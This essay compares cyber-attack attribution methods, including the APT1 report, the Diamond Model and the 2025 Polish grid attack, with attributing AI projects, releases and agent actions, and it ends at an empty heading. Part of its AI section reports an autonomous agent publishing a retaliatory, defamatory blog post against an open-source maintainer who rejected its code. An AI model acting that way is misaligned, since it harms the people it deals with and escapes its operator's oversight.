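# What cyber attribution teaches about attributing dangerous AI development

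## What attribution is, and what there is to attribute in AI

Attribution is the judgement of who is responsible for an act, made with a stated degree of confidence. The term is used mostly in computer security, where police forces, intelligence agencies and private companies try to work out who broke into a computer system, and governments sometimes announce the answer. A cyber operation is a deliberate attempt to enter, spy on, damage or disable someone else's computers. Lin's essay for the Hoover Institution, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, starts a step earlier, with a machine that isn't working as it should, such as a computer that freezes or a cash machine that pours banknotes onto the street. The cause may be a bug or a user's mistake. The incident counts as an intrusion only if investigators find that somebody meant harm, and they usually don't look for a culprit until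 then.

Intruders leave traces. Servers log the numerical internet address of each computer that connects to them, and when it connected. Malware (malicious software) left on a victim's disk may contain text such as a user name that its author also uses elsewhere. Investigators can guess an intruder's nationality from the language setting of a keyboard, and their time zone from the hours they work. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also records the victims' industries and regions. Any of these clues can mislead, because intruders work through other people's machines and can plant evidence.

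Lin invents a case to show why the culprit's name matters and why "who did it?" has several right answers. Someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84, but George has taken control of it from Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose leader is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. The administrator in San Francisco wants his files to stop disappearing, so he only needs to identify Karen's machine and block it. A prosecutor needs to identify George. A government that wants to deter the next attack, through sanctions or other means, needs to identify whoever was behind George, because that party could hire someone else. Specialists also divide attribution into three levels: tactical or technical (which tools and machines were used),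 operational (which group ran the operation and why) and strategic (which state or leadership is responsible). These levels overlap with Lin's machine, person and responsible party but don't match them exactly.

The planned response also determines how sure policymakers need to be. Lin expects them to want firmer grounds for a military strike than for a diplomatic protest, and firmer grounds for acting against a powerful country than against an isolated one.

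### A project, a release and an act

Somebody might want to attribute at least three things in AI, and they have less in common than readers might assume from the shared word "attribution".

One thing to attribute is a project, which means establishing who is training what. An AI project is an organised effort to build an AI system, including its staff, chips, data and training runs. A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Suppose two governments have agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, and one suspects a hidden run on the other's territory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together.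 The owner of each site may be publicly known while nobody outside knows what the chips are computing, whereas investigators of a cyber intrusion usually know what was done but not who did it.

A release is a model that has appeared in public, and attributing it means establishing who made it. Some releases are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others are available only through an online service, and the provider keeps the weights. On 11 March 2026 a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared without a maker's name on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (Baptista, 2026) lists the reasons for suspecting the Chinese company DeepSeek. Hunter Alpha gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, as did DeepSeek's own chatbot. Its advertised size, a trillion weights, and the length of text it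 could handle matched what Chinese media expected of DeepSeek's next model. Daniel Dewhurst, an engineer who had analysed the model, thought its style of reasoning was the strongest signal, because such a style is hard to disguise. Umur Ozkul, who had tested it, disagreed because he saw differences from DeepSeek's existing systems in its architecture and its handling of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

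Ozkul was right. Hunter Alpha was an early test version of a model by Xiaomi, the phone and electric car maker, as The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reported after the company acknowledged it. The head of Xiaomi's model team had worked at DeepSeek, which might explain some of the likeness, though that is a guess. Xiaomi itself, rather than outsiders, identified the model a week after it appeared. Another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had similarly claimed an anonymous model called Pony Alpha after five days in February.

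Even a signed release may only partly identify who made a model, because models can be built from other models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset, to change how it behaves. A company can fine-tune someone else's open-weight model and publish the result under a new name. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model gains some of the older one's abilities without its maker needing the older one's weights. In 2026, US accusers alleged that Chinese AI companies had used distillation.

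Attribution can also concern acts by an AI agent, a program in which a model takes a series of steps by itself, such as running code or posting messages. The task is then to establish whose agent it was. AI agents carried out the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but a smaller case shows the difficulty more simply. In February 2026 an account on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a change to Matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal because an AI had evidently written it. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

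Nobody knew who ran the agent. Shambaugh examined its activity logs, much as an investigator of an intrusion would, and described what he found in a post preserved as AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent had worked for 59 hours straight and published the hit piece eight hours in, which he took as good evidence that it was acting autonomously at the time. He could not determine from the logs whether a person had instructed it beforehand to retaliate against anyone who stood in its way. He also tried the working-hours clue, but it failed because much of the agent's activity was replies to others, so he suspected that the daily pattern reflected the habits of American users rather than its operator's.

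The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, in The Decoder, reports that he ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. He claimed that he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it went up. Shambaugh believes him, although the man left the agent running for six more days. If the claim is true, the person who answers for the act did not choose it, and he is further removed from it than whoever hired George was from what George did.

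Investigators also need to check confessions. Lin points out that analysts would examine the evidence in the same way if a party openly claimed responsibility for an attack. Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming the agent to prove they controlled it by posting a key on one of its accounts.

Investigators of intrusions trace connections, group incidents that share traces, compare code, check for planted evidence and, when governments agree, accuse a culprit jointly. Which of these practices work probably depends on whether the thing to be attributed is an AI project, a release or an agent's act, and some may work for none of them. Activity logs were the natural place to start with MJ Rathbun, but they were no help to the people guessing who had made Hunter Alpha, who had only the model's behaviour and its profile page. OpenRouter presumably knew who had supplied the model, but it did not reply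 to Reuters.

### Confidence and false accusations

Analysts commonly rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high. In the US definitions that Lin reproduces, high confidence generally requires high-quality information or a question that allows a solid answer, but a high-confidence judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but isn't corroborated enough to justify high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or doubtful, or that the analyst has concerns about the sources.

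Confidence differs from likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives US intelligence analysts seven bands of likelihood. For instance, "likely" means 55 to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99%. Confidence describes how good the grounds for such an estimate are. Someone who has examined a coin can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone with a single informant might put the chance that a suspect is guilty at 80% but have low confidence in that figure.

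The rules forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Lin quotes an older US estimate that did this, in which analysts assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable nuclear material. A reader can hardly tell from that how worried to be. The National Intelligence University found that most US intelligence organisations agreed on the three confidence levels but disagreed on the criteria for them. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that the governments it studied gave a confidence level or a likelihood in only a few of their public accusations.

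A stated confidence level can still rest on bad arithmetic, and with automated tests it is easy to consider the false-positive rate but ignore the base rate. The false-positive rate is how often a test flags an innocent party, and the base rate is how common the thing sought is among all the cases. Suppose that 1,000 new models appear in a year and that the makers of 10 of them secretly distilled one company's model. The company has a test that catches 90% of such copies and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent models. It flags 9 of the 10 copies but also 99 of the 990 innocent models, so 99 of the 108 accusations would be false. If half of the 1,000 models had been copies, the same test would have flagged 450 copies and 50 innocent models, and 90% of the accusations would have been correct.

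More evidence repairs this, on one condition. Lin compares attribution to a set of weak radars that all detect a target at the same place and time. Each sighting alone is doubtful, but if the radars work independently of one another it is very unlikely that all of them are wrong. Suppose that the company in the example runs further tests of the same accuracy, each independent of the others, and keeps only the models that every test has flagged:

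| Tests that flagged the model | Copies remaining | Innocent models remaining | Share that are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| One | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Two | about 8 | about 10 | 45% |
| Three | about 7 | about 1 | 88% |

The figures in the lower rows don't hold if the tests share a weakness. Several clues linked Hunter Alpha to DeepSeek, but its size and text length matched rumours about an unreleased model, and other companies could have chosen the same specifications. More clues of that sort would not have moved the case far down the table.

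Base rates matter more for some AI questions than for others. After a computer intrusion, investigators know that somebody did it, just as they know that somebody made Hunter Alpha and somebody ran MJ Rathbun. But a government that scans data centres for a forbidden training run, or a company that screens its rivals' models for distillation, may be looking for something nobody has done, and will still get false positives.

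### Who decides what is dangerous

An intrusion is wrong mostly because the computer's owner did not permit it. Proving that one occurred can still be hard. In another of Lin's examples, a spreadsheet disappears and network records show that a supervisor's computer deleted it, but she denies doing so. She may be lying or have forgotten, someone may have tricked her, or an intruder may have used her computer. But each possibility is a claim about something that has already happened, and enough evidence would settle it.

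Calling AI development dangerous is mostly a claim about what the resulting system might do, or what people might do with it. Experts can agree on every fact about a training run and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. So someone with authority has to set a rule before anyone can break it. Within a country, that is a legislature or regulator, and between countries, it is the governments that sign an agreement. Scher and Thiergart treat verification as a check on whether another party is following rules that both have accepted. They suggest that the ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough. They judge the science too immature for that and fall back on limiting the amount of computation used in training.

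A limit of this kind is useful because it turns the offence into a number that an inspector can check, but the number is only a stand-in for danger. Scher and Thiergart call the size of a run a proxy for risk only "sometimes", and they allow that future rules may have to cover the work done on a model after its main training, or its everyday use. A government can therefore prove a breach of the limit without showing that the model is dangerous.

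The contrast with cyber operations is not absolute, since governments also disagree about when a state must answer for hackers on its soil. But that disagreement is about who is responsible for a break-in, whereas in AI it can be unclear whether anyone did anything wrong. Xiaomi puzzled many people by launching Hunter Alpha anonymously, but anonymous test launches are common practice. Shambaugh calls what MJ Rathbun wrote defamation, a wrong that courts already know how to define. A training run that is still under way may not have harmed anyone yet, and without an agreed rule, an accuser can only predict harm.

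## How investigators get from technical traces to a responsible state

Intruders leave traces on machines, but a government that wants to protest or impose sanctions has to name another government. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe how investigators get from those traces to the responsible state. They treat attribution as a way of reducing uncertainty on three levels, each with its own questions and experts, rather than as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve.

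On the technical level, forensic analysts try to find out how the intruders got in, which servers sent the malware its instructions, whether parts of the code have appeared in other attacks, and what hours the intruders worked. They also look for mistakes. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a user name he had used years earlier to ask for technical help, and the older post included an email address with his real name.

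On the operational level, analysts combine the forensic findings with other information and develop competing hypotheses about the attack as a whole and the kind of attacker behind it. They ask what preparation it took, whether it belongs to a longer campaign, whether an insider helped and what was happening politically at the time. The preparation required can narrow the list of suspects, as it did with Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and, to test the code, centrifuges of the same type, which are expensive and hard to get. Rid and Buchanan conclude that few governments, and probably no private group, could have managed it.

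On the strategic level, senior analysts and political leaders decide who is responsible, why they did it and how to respond. Rid and Buchanan want them to question the preliminary findings, ask for other explanations and, if enough is at stake, have a second team repeat the whole investigation. Unlike many specialists, Rid and Buchanan assign questions about the group's identity and motive to this level.

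They arrange these questions in a diagram called the Q Model. The Q stands mainly for "questions", and the letter's tail represents explaining the result to outsiders. They deliberately avoided a flowchart or checklist because the analysts they consulted distrusted any fixed sequence. An investigation can even start at the top, when an intelligence source leads officials to suspect an operation before any technician has noticed it. Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, object that the Q Model is a picture of its authors' ideas rather than a model in the social-science sense. That's fair, since nobody could calculate or predict anything with it, but it still works as a list of questions an accuser should be able to answer.

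### Why uncertainty grows on the way up

Forensic evidence may show how an intruder got in, but rarely why. Suppose analysts are 95% sure that they have traced the right machines. If they have, they are 90% sure that a particular group was using them, and if that is also right, they are 80% sure that a government directed the group. Multiplying these figures gives a 68% chance that the government was responsible. The numbers are invented, and Rid and Buchanan distrust formulas in this field because abstraction can hide a lack of insight. But the example shows that more malware samples may not help much, since raising the first figure from 95% to 99% raises the result only to 71%.

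Evidence about the later steps helps more, and it usually comes from outside the victim's network. Intelligence officers call the range of sources available to an investigation its aperture. Rid and Buchanan's example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions at the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies that was discovered in 1998. The case at first overwhelmed the FBI. Military intelligence staff then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. With this evidence, they attributed the breaches to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An intercepted order can tie a government to an operation directly, even if nobody finds the machines.

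Rid and Buchanan sum up their argument in the phrase "attribution is what states make of it". They mean that the quality of an attribution depends on how much skill, time, money and political capital a government puts into it. That investment depends largely on how much damage the attack did. The government also decides when the evidence is good enough to act on, but a careful adversary leaves fewer traces, and a crisis may force a decision before the analysts have finished.

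This arrangement favours countries with large intelligence agencies, which can draw on a wider range of sources than any company can. It also lets one government gather the evidence, set the standard and choose the response, so its prejudices can affect every level of the process. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to Shia activists inside Saudi Arabia. The investigators might readily assume that Iran had given the orders, even with little evidence of a link.

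Lin's categories of machine, person and responsible party are possible answers to the attribution question, whereas Rid and Buchanan divide up the work of investigating. Karen's computer can be a complete answer for Lin, but Rid and Buchanan would count it as one technical finding among many. They also treat individuals mainly as a route to an organisation. Hackers don't wear uniforms as soldiers do, so investigators may have to follow one to his office to learn who employs him. Lin's prosecutor, by contrast, can stop once he has identified the hacker. Lin has no separate category for groups, so George's crime gang falls somewhere between George and whoever wanted the attack.

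The schemes differ most over the top level. In Lin's story, the Russian security officer has dinner with his friend the gang leader two weeks before the attack. They don't talk about hacking, but the officer mentions that a US military facility in San Francisco is giving him trouble. A perfect recording of that dinner would not settle whether Russia is responsible. Rid and Buchanan say facts are scarcest at the strategic level, and Lin adds that naming the responsible party also takes legal and political judgement, which more facts can't replace.

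### From Shanghai addresses to Unit 61398

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) follows a single accusation through every level. The US security company accused a unit of China's army of stealing data from 141 organisations since 2006. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's label for a capable group that stays inside its victims' networks for a long time. Three years earlier, Mandiant had written that it could not determine how far the Chinese government was involved. Other researchers also suspected Beijing but were reluctant to accuse it without solid evidence, according to Zero Day's *How the Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China's PLA Hackers Came to Be*.

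Mandiant's best evidence came from the infrastructure the group used. The group usually reached its victims through hop points, which were mostly computers it had broken into elsewhere. Over two years, Mandiant recorded 1,905 logins to these hop points from 832 internet addresses, 788 of them in four blocks of addresses in Shanghai. In 97% of the logins, the intruder's keyboard was set to simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. The intruders also set up relays that passed victims' traffic back to them, and 613 of the 614 receiving addresses were in the same four blocks. One machine in Shanghai might have been hijacked by someone elsewhere, but hundreds of them over two years are hard to explain unless the operators were there. The only alternative Mandiant saw was that someone had impersonated Shanghai operators for years without making a mistake.

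The next step, from Shanghai to the district of Pudong, is much weaker. It matters because Unit 61398, the army unit that Mandiant accused, has its headquarters there. Mandiant states in its summary that two of the four blocks are allocated to Pudong. The detailed evidence is a contact address in the registration records, on Pudong Avenue, for the internet provider China Unicom. A provider's office needn't be near its customers, and the four blocks together contain more than half a million IP addresses.

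Mandiant also traced three of the people involved. One of them, who called himself UglyGorilla, asked a professor in January 2004 whether China had "cyber troops", in an online discussion on a Chinese military website. Later that year he used the same email address to register an internet domain that the group was still using in 2013. The email address also appeared in a leaked membership list of a hacking forum, which he had joined from one of the four Shanghai blocks. These records tie the nickname firmly to the group, but the man's real name is less certain, because Mandiant took "Wang Dong" from an account with the same nickname on another site.

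His link to the army was even weaker, since plenty of young men are curious about cyber troops. A second hacker, DOTA, often used the password "2j3c1k", which Mandiant read as an abbreviation for second bureau, third division, first section. That reading fits, because Unit 61398 is the second bureau of the army's signals intelligence department, but it is still a guess. Rid and Buchanan interviewed security companies and found that they disagree about how much such research into online identities is worth.

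To get from the group to the unit, Mandiant compared descriptions. Public Chinese sources showed that the unit recruited people with computing skills and good English, and occupied a 12-storey building that Mandiant thought could house about 2,000 people. The hackers also needed English, and worked on a scale that required a large staff. Some of the other matches are poorer than they look:

- Of the 141 victims, 87% had their headquarters in English-speaking countries. But Mandiant found victims largely by responding to breaches, and an American company probably sees more American ones.
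- The group had attacked at least four of the seven industries that China's five-year plan called strategic. It had attacked 20 industries in all, so some overlap was likely anyway.
- An internal memo showed that China Telecom had agreed to provide special fibre-optic connections for the unit. But the four Shanghai blocks belonged to China Unicom, and only 2 of the 832 login addresses belonged to China Telecom's Shanghai network.

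Mandiant concluded that the group was either Unit 61398 or a secret organisation of mainland Chinese speakers doing the same kind of work right outside the unit's gates. By placing the group at the gates, Mandiant assumed a location that the Pudong evidence only weakly supports. It also left out other possibilities, such as contractors working for the unit, or another Chinese agency in the same city. Mandiant itself was tracking more than 20 groups that it traced to China. The group may well have been Unit 61398, but that conclusion deserves less confidence than the finding that the hackers worked from Shanghai.

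If the group is part of the army, the final step to the state is short, because the army answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. Mandiant also argued that a government that watches the internet so closely must have noticed the group, but that would only prove the government tolerated it. Grindal and colleagues cite a scale by the security scholar Jason Healey, on which a state may employ hackers, contract the work out, encourage it or permit it. Forensic evidence often can't distinguish these cases, even when investigators know who did the hacking.

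In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged Wang Dong and four other members of Unit 61398 with computer fraud, economic espionage and other crimes. The indictment described six victim organisations in western Pennsylvania and what the hackers had taken from them, but Rid and Buchanan found less forensic detail in it than in Mandiant's report. They thought the indictment implied that prosecutors could produce more if they had to. China replied that the US had fabricated the evidence, according to Security Affairs' *FireEye-Mandiant data confirms DOJ's Findings on APT1*.

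The indictment says the hackers set their control system to be active during business hours in Shanghai and switched it off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Mandiant had left the timing of the logins out of its 2013 report, although the Taipei Times (2013) had already described working days that began at 8am Beijing time and sometimes lasted until midnight. After the indictment, FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, published an analysis of the logins. Most fell between 8am and 6pm from Monday to Friday, with a lunch break of about two hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China*. These hours suggest that the hacking was a job rather than a hobby, but the hackers could have worked for a contractor. The hours also don't identify Shanghai as the location, because all of China uses Beijing time, and Singapore and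 Perth share it.

Outsiders can't tell how much the indictment should add to their confidence. Mandiant used only unclassified information, and US agencies had sources it did not. But the charges came 15 months after Mandiant's report, and the prosecutors may have started from it, in which case the two accusations are not fully independent.

Secret intelligence could strengthen the step from group to unit, where Mandiant had to compare descriptions. An intercepted message in which an officer assigned a target would be stronger evidence than any number of extra malware samples. Lin mentions monitoring tools placed in advance in networks that an adversary is likely to use. Such tools reportedly helped the US attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. A government that publishes such evidence may reveal where its tools are, but if it keeps the evidence secret, the public has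 to take its word. Rid and Buchanan think that governments keep too much secret, because published details make an accusation more credible and let other experts improve the attribution.

### The same levels for an AI project

An AI project raises questions on the same three levels. The technical ones are where the training takes place, what chips the site holds and what model they are producing. On the operational level, investigators need to know which organisation runs the work and what it wants the model for. The strategic question is whether a government directs the project, funds it or merely tolerates it. How hard each question is depends on how open the project is:

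| Level | APT1 in 2013 | A company that trains openly | A secret training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Detailed records of servers and malware | Site may be public, but the chips' workload is hidden | Site unknown |
| Operational | Unit 61398, inferred from matching descriptions | Company names itself, but outsiders can't check its aim | Organisation and aim unknown |
| Strategic | Chinese leadership, if the unit is right | State's role unclear | One state may be under suspicion from the start |

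The disputed step in the APT1 case was identifying the organisation. That step is unnecessary when a company puts its name on its own data centre, though the name may be only the landlord's, because owners of data centres rent chips to other organisations. The hard part is then establishing what the company is trying to do. Investigators can often guess what spies want from what they look for. The code of one espionage operation, Ouroboros, contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". A training run has no victim from which investigators could infer a motive, and the same general-purpose model might serve a call centre or a weapons laboratory. Better clues would be the data that the developers collect, the abilities they test for and the customers who get early access. Most of that information stays inside the company, so investigators would need informants, documents or intercepted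 messages sooner than they do after an intrusion.

Healey's scale of government backing fits AI well enough: a state can run its own laboratory, order a model from a company, subsidise the company or leave it alone. But backing is harder to interpret in AI, because hackers with government funding stand out, whereas AI companies with public grants, state investors or cheap electricity may be quite ordinary. Suppose that in some country 90% of the projects that the government secretly directs receive public money, and so do 60% of the others. If investigators first put the chance of secret direction at 10%, finding public money would raise it to only about 14%. Evidence that a ministry had set the training goals or would receive the weights before anyone else would be more useful. Whether either fact makes the state answerable for what the company does is a legal question with its own tests.

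With a secret run, investigators may have to work in the opposite direction. A government might suspect a rival state first and then look for the site, perhaps through physical traces such as power use. Rid and Buchanan accept that an investigation can start from the top, but their warning about prejudice matters even more here, because officials who already have a culprit in mind may mistake an ordinary data centre for the secret site.

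Individuals could also help investigators trace a secret training run. Identifying one engineer may not matter alone, but he could lead investigators to his employer, as UglyGorilla was supposed to. Mandiant learned some of what it knew about Unit 61398 from academic papers that listed the unit as an affiliation. AI researchers also like to publish, so a secret project would have to stop them or hire people willing not to.

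## Grouping activity and naming actors before they are identified

Mandiant followed the APT1 hackers for years before it accused an army unit, so its analysts needed a way to track them without knowing who they were. Security companies do this with activity clusters, which are sets of incidents that analysts group because they share traces. Analysts label each cluster and add new incidents when the evidence fits. Defenders can use a cluster before anyone identifies the group's members, because it helps to know how the group usually breaks in.

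### How analysts build a cluster

Unit 42 and others describe intrusions with a scheme that Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013) set out for the US Defense Department in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*. Its smallest unit is the event, a single step in an intrusion, which has four features: an adversary uses a capability (a tool or technique) over some infrastructure (such as a server) against a victim. These features form the corners of a diamond, and analysts work along its edges from known features to unknown ones. For instance, malware on a victim's disk may contain the address of a server, and the server's records may lead to more victims. Analysts also note when each event happened and how confident they are in each feature. Most features are unknown at first, usually including the adversary, and analysts use these gaps to decide what to look for next.

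An activity thread is the ordered series of events in one adversary's operation against one victim. To group related threads, analysts first decide what question the grouping should answer. They then choose which features to compare and give each a weight, with 1 for the most important. The question matters because the features that suggest the same people carried out two attacks may differ from those that suggest the same programmer wrote the tools used in both.

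Caltagirone and his co-authors illustrate this with 17 events and threads. Their rule puts two threads in the same group if both follow the same three-step process and each includes an event with the same internet address and the same malware file. The analyst must have at least medium confidence in those matches. The rule produces three groups and leaves two events and one thread ungrouped, which is better than forcing them into a group.

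One wrong link can lead to others. If two unrelated attackers use the same public hacking tool or rent servers from the same company, an analyst might put them in one cluster. The analyst will then compare new incidents with the traces of both attackers, so the cluster can absorb more and more unrelated activity. Caltagirone and colleagues therefore want analysts to re-examine their groups periodically and, if they find a mistake, to change the grouping rule as well as the membership.

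The Diamond Model leaves open how much evidence a group needs before it deserves a name. Unit 42 has published minimum standards for this, which Wilhoit and Falcone, in *From clusters to actors*, presented at a conference in September 2025. The standards have three levels:

| Level | Example of a label | What Unit 42 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Activity cluster | CL-STA-0001 | Usually two or more related events and a written reason for linking them |
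| Temporary threat group | TGR-STA-0001 | Confidence that a single actor is involved, normally after at least six months of observation |
| Named threat actor | Stately Taurus | High confidence, several reliable sources and multiple pieces of evidence at every corner of the diamond |

STA in a label means that analysts suspect a state is behind the activity. Other tags indicate crime, a mixture of the two or an unknown motive. Analysts need little evidence to define a cluster. Three reports would be enough if one bank received an email with a malicious file, another found the same file on its computers and a blog post linked the file to a suspected email campaign.

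Promotion requires closer analysis. Analysts examine the exact commands and settings a group uses as well as its general techniques, and they treat a sudden change of methods or targets as a sign that they may have mistaken two actors for one. They also grade the reliability of each source from A to F and the credibility of each piece of information from 1 to 6. An internet address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because many unrelated services can use it. An analyst can raise its credibility grade if, for example, the address is written into malware that is communicating with it during a live incident. A board drawn from several research teams reviews each promotion.

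This can take a long time. Unit 42 described the Bookworm malware in 2015, linked the activity to the group Stately Taurus in 2023, and finished linking the malware itself to the group in 2025. The company allows faster promotion when a major incident yields a lot of good data. Its account of the framework gives no error rate, so the six months seem to be a sensible rule of thumb rather than a tested threshold.

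Other companies have their own provisional labels. Mandiant labels uncategorised clusters "UNC" followed by a number, and Microsoft uses "Storm" followed by a number.

### Why the names don't match

A group's name depends on which company is tracking it, as ITPro's *Confused at all the threat group names* explains. The group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard is also known as Cozy Bear, APT29 and UNC2452. UNC2452 is a provisional label that is still used alongside the permanent names.

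Different companies' names often refer to different sets of incidents, because each company sees different victims and draws its own boundaries between groups. Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial equipment, tracks two groups called Electrum and Kamacite. Both overlap with the group that other companies call Sandworm (The Hacker News, 2026), so Electrum is not simply Dragos's name for Sandworm.

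In June 2025 Microsoft and another security company, CrowdStrike (2025), announced that they would match up their names for threat actors. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* describes a list of actors that both companies track, with each company's names for them. Unit 42 and Google's Mandiant were to contribute later. The list helps a defender who reads about Cozy Bear in one report and Midnight Blizzard in another see that both names refer to the same actor. But Microsoft did not intend it as a single naming standard, and a list of aliases can't reconcile groups that only partly overlap. It also can't help when two companies assign the same attack to different groups, as happened in Poland six months later.

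### The attack on Poland's energy grid

On 29 December 2025 hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They damaged control equipment and tried to destroy data with wipers, a type of malware made for that purpose. The electricity stayed on. By the end of January, three teams had published their views on who was responsible, and in July the UK and EU governments gave theirs:

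| Source | Culprit | Stated confidence | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESET, a Slovak security company | Sandworm | Medium, for the wiper only | Malware and methods |
| Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* | Electrum | Moderate | Its work on the response to the attack |
| CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from a national response team | A cluster called Static Tundra | None | Hacked servers and routers |
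| UK and EU governments | Centre 16 of the FSB | None in the UK announcement | None in the UK announcement |

All the teams pointed to Russia, but they disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible. Analysts commonly attribute Sandworm to a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, while an FBI report of August 2025 had connected Static Tundra, under other names, to the FSB's Centre 16, as Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency* notes.

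Much of the disagreement comes from what each team could see. ESET had its security software on the machines of one victim, where it blocked a wiper it named DynoWiper. It could not see how the attackers had got in. CERT Polska could compare several victims and used commercial records of internet traffic, which led it to more hijacked devices. It then found that the communication between these devices largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had described as Static Tundra's. Both teams came across a server that the attackers used to relay traffic. ESET traced it to a children's programming school in Vladivostok, which had probably been hacked too, and did not use it in its attribution. CERT Polska included it in the infrastructure it analysed.

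ESET and CERT Polska also weighed the same evidence differently. The attackers had spread DynoWiper through Group Policy, a Windows feature that lets administrators run software on every computer in an organisation. Sandworm often does this, and ESET saw other similarities between DynoWiper and a wiper that Sandworm had used in Ukraine. But ESET found no strong similarity in the code of the scripts that spread the two wipers. CERT Polska thought DynoWiper wasn't similar enough to Sandworm's older tools to support an attribution. Its caution seems right here, since any intruder with administrator rights could use Group Policy, and ESET and others had published accounts of Sandworm doing so.

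Each theory also implied that the group had departed from its known behavior. Sandworm had usually hidden its work in Poland, either by spying quietly or by disguising destruction as extortion. Static Tundra was known for its interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before. ESET also argued that it knew of no group other than Sandworm that had recently used wipers against targets in the EU. This was a reasonable use of base rates, since ESET had investigated more than ten destructive Sandworm incidents in 2025 alone, but the same reasoning would misattribute the first such attack by another group.

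Both teams could have been right if one group had broken in and another had done the damage. ESET raised this possibility because in 2025 it had seen a group called UAC-0099 break into Ukrainian networks and hand them over to Sandworm. But the Polish evidence doesn't fit a complete handover well. CERT Polska reported that the attackers used infrastructure like Static Tundra's both to break in and to deploy the wiper, and that they used one hacked server to log in to several victims' networks and to run DynoWiper directly. Sandworm might still have supplied software or advice, and CERT Polska said it could not determine whether the group had taken part.

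The wiper used against the manufacturing company gave analysts even less evidence. CERT Polska concluded that a large language model had probably written most of it. One part contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The script also had no distinctive features, so CERT Polska left it out of the attribution. If more intruders have AI models write their malware, the capability corner of the diamond may become less useful for identifying them.

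In July 2026 the UK and EU member states attributed the attack to Centre 16 when they announced joint sanctions. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* contains no technical evidence. The governments may have had intercepted messages, or they may have relied largely on CERT Polska, in which case their finding adds little independent support. The attribution to Centre 16 fits Static Tundra much better than Sandworm, and if it is correct, ESET and Dragos probably named the wrong group. Neither had claimed more than medium or moderate confidence.

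Even so, "Centre 16" and "Static Tundra" don't mean the same thing. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* describes the centre as controlling various groups, including Turla, and the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) connects Turla's activity to Unit 61240 within the centre. Analysts using the Diamond Model can place such groups in an "activity group family", which keeps them separate but records that the same organisation funds or directs them. A government that names the organisation hasn't necessarily identified which of its groups carried out the activity.

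Provisional judgements can also persist after the evidence no longer supports them. In August 2026, a month after the governments' finding, Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* still reported that the attack had been attributed to Sandworm.

Another attack on 29 December 2025 hit a smaller heating plant that serves about 50,000 people. The plant's operators had blamed a contractor's mistake, but CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks. It needed more than three months to reconstruct what had happened. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the intruders reached the plant through a wind farm they had already hacked, then disabled network devices as they had at other sites. The shared route, methods and date would easily satisfy a linking rule,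 but analysts can be confident that two attacks belong together without saying who carried them out. CERT Polska named no culprit for this attack, as The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* points out.

### A provisional label for an AI developer

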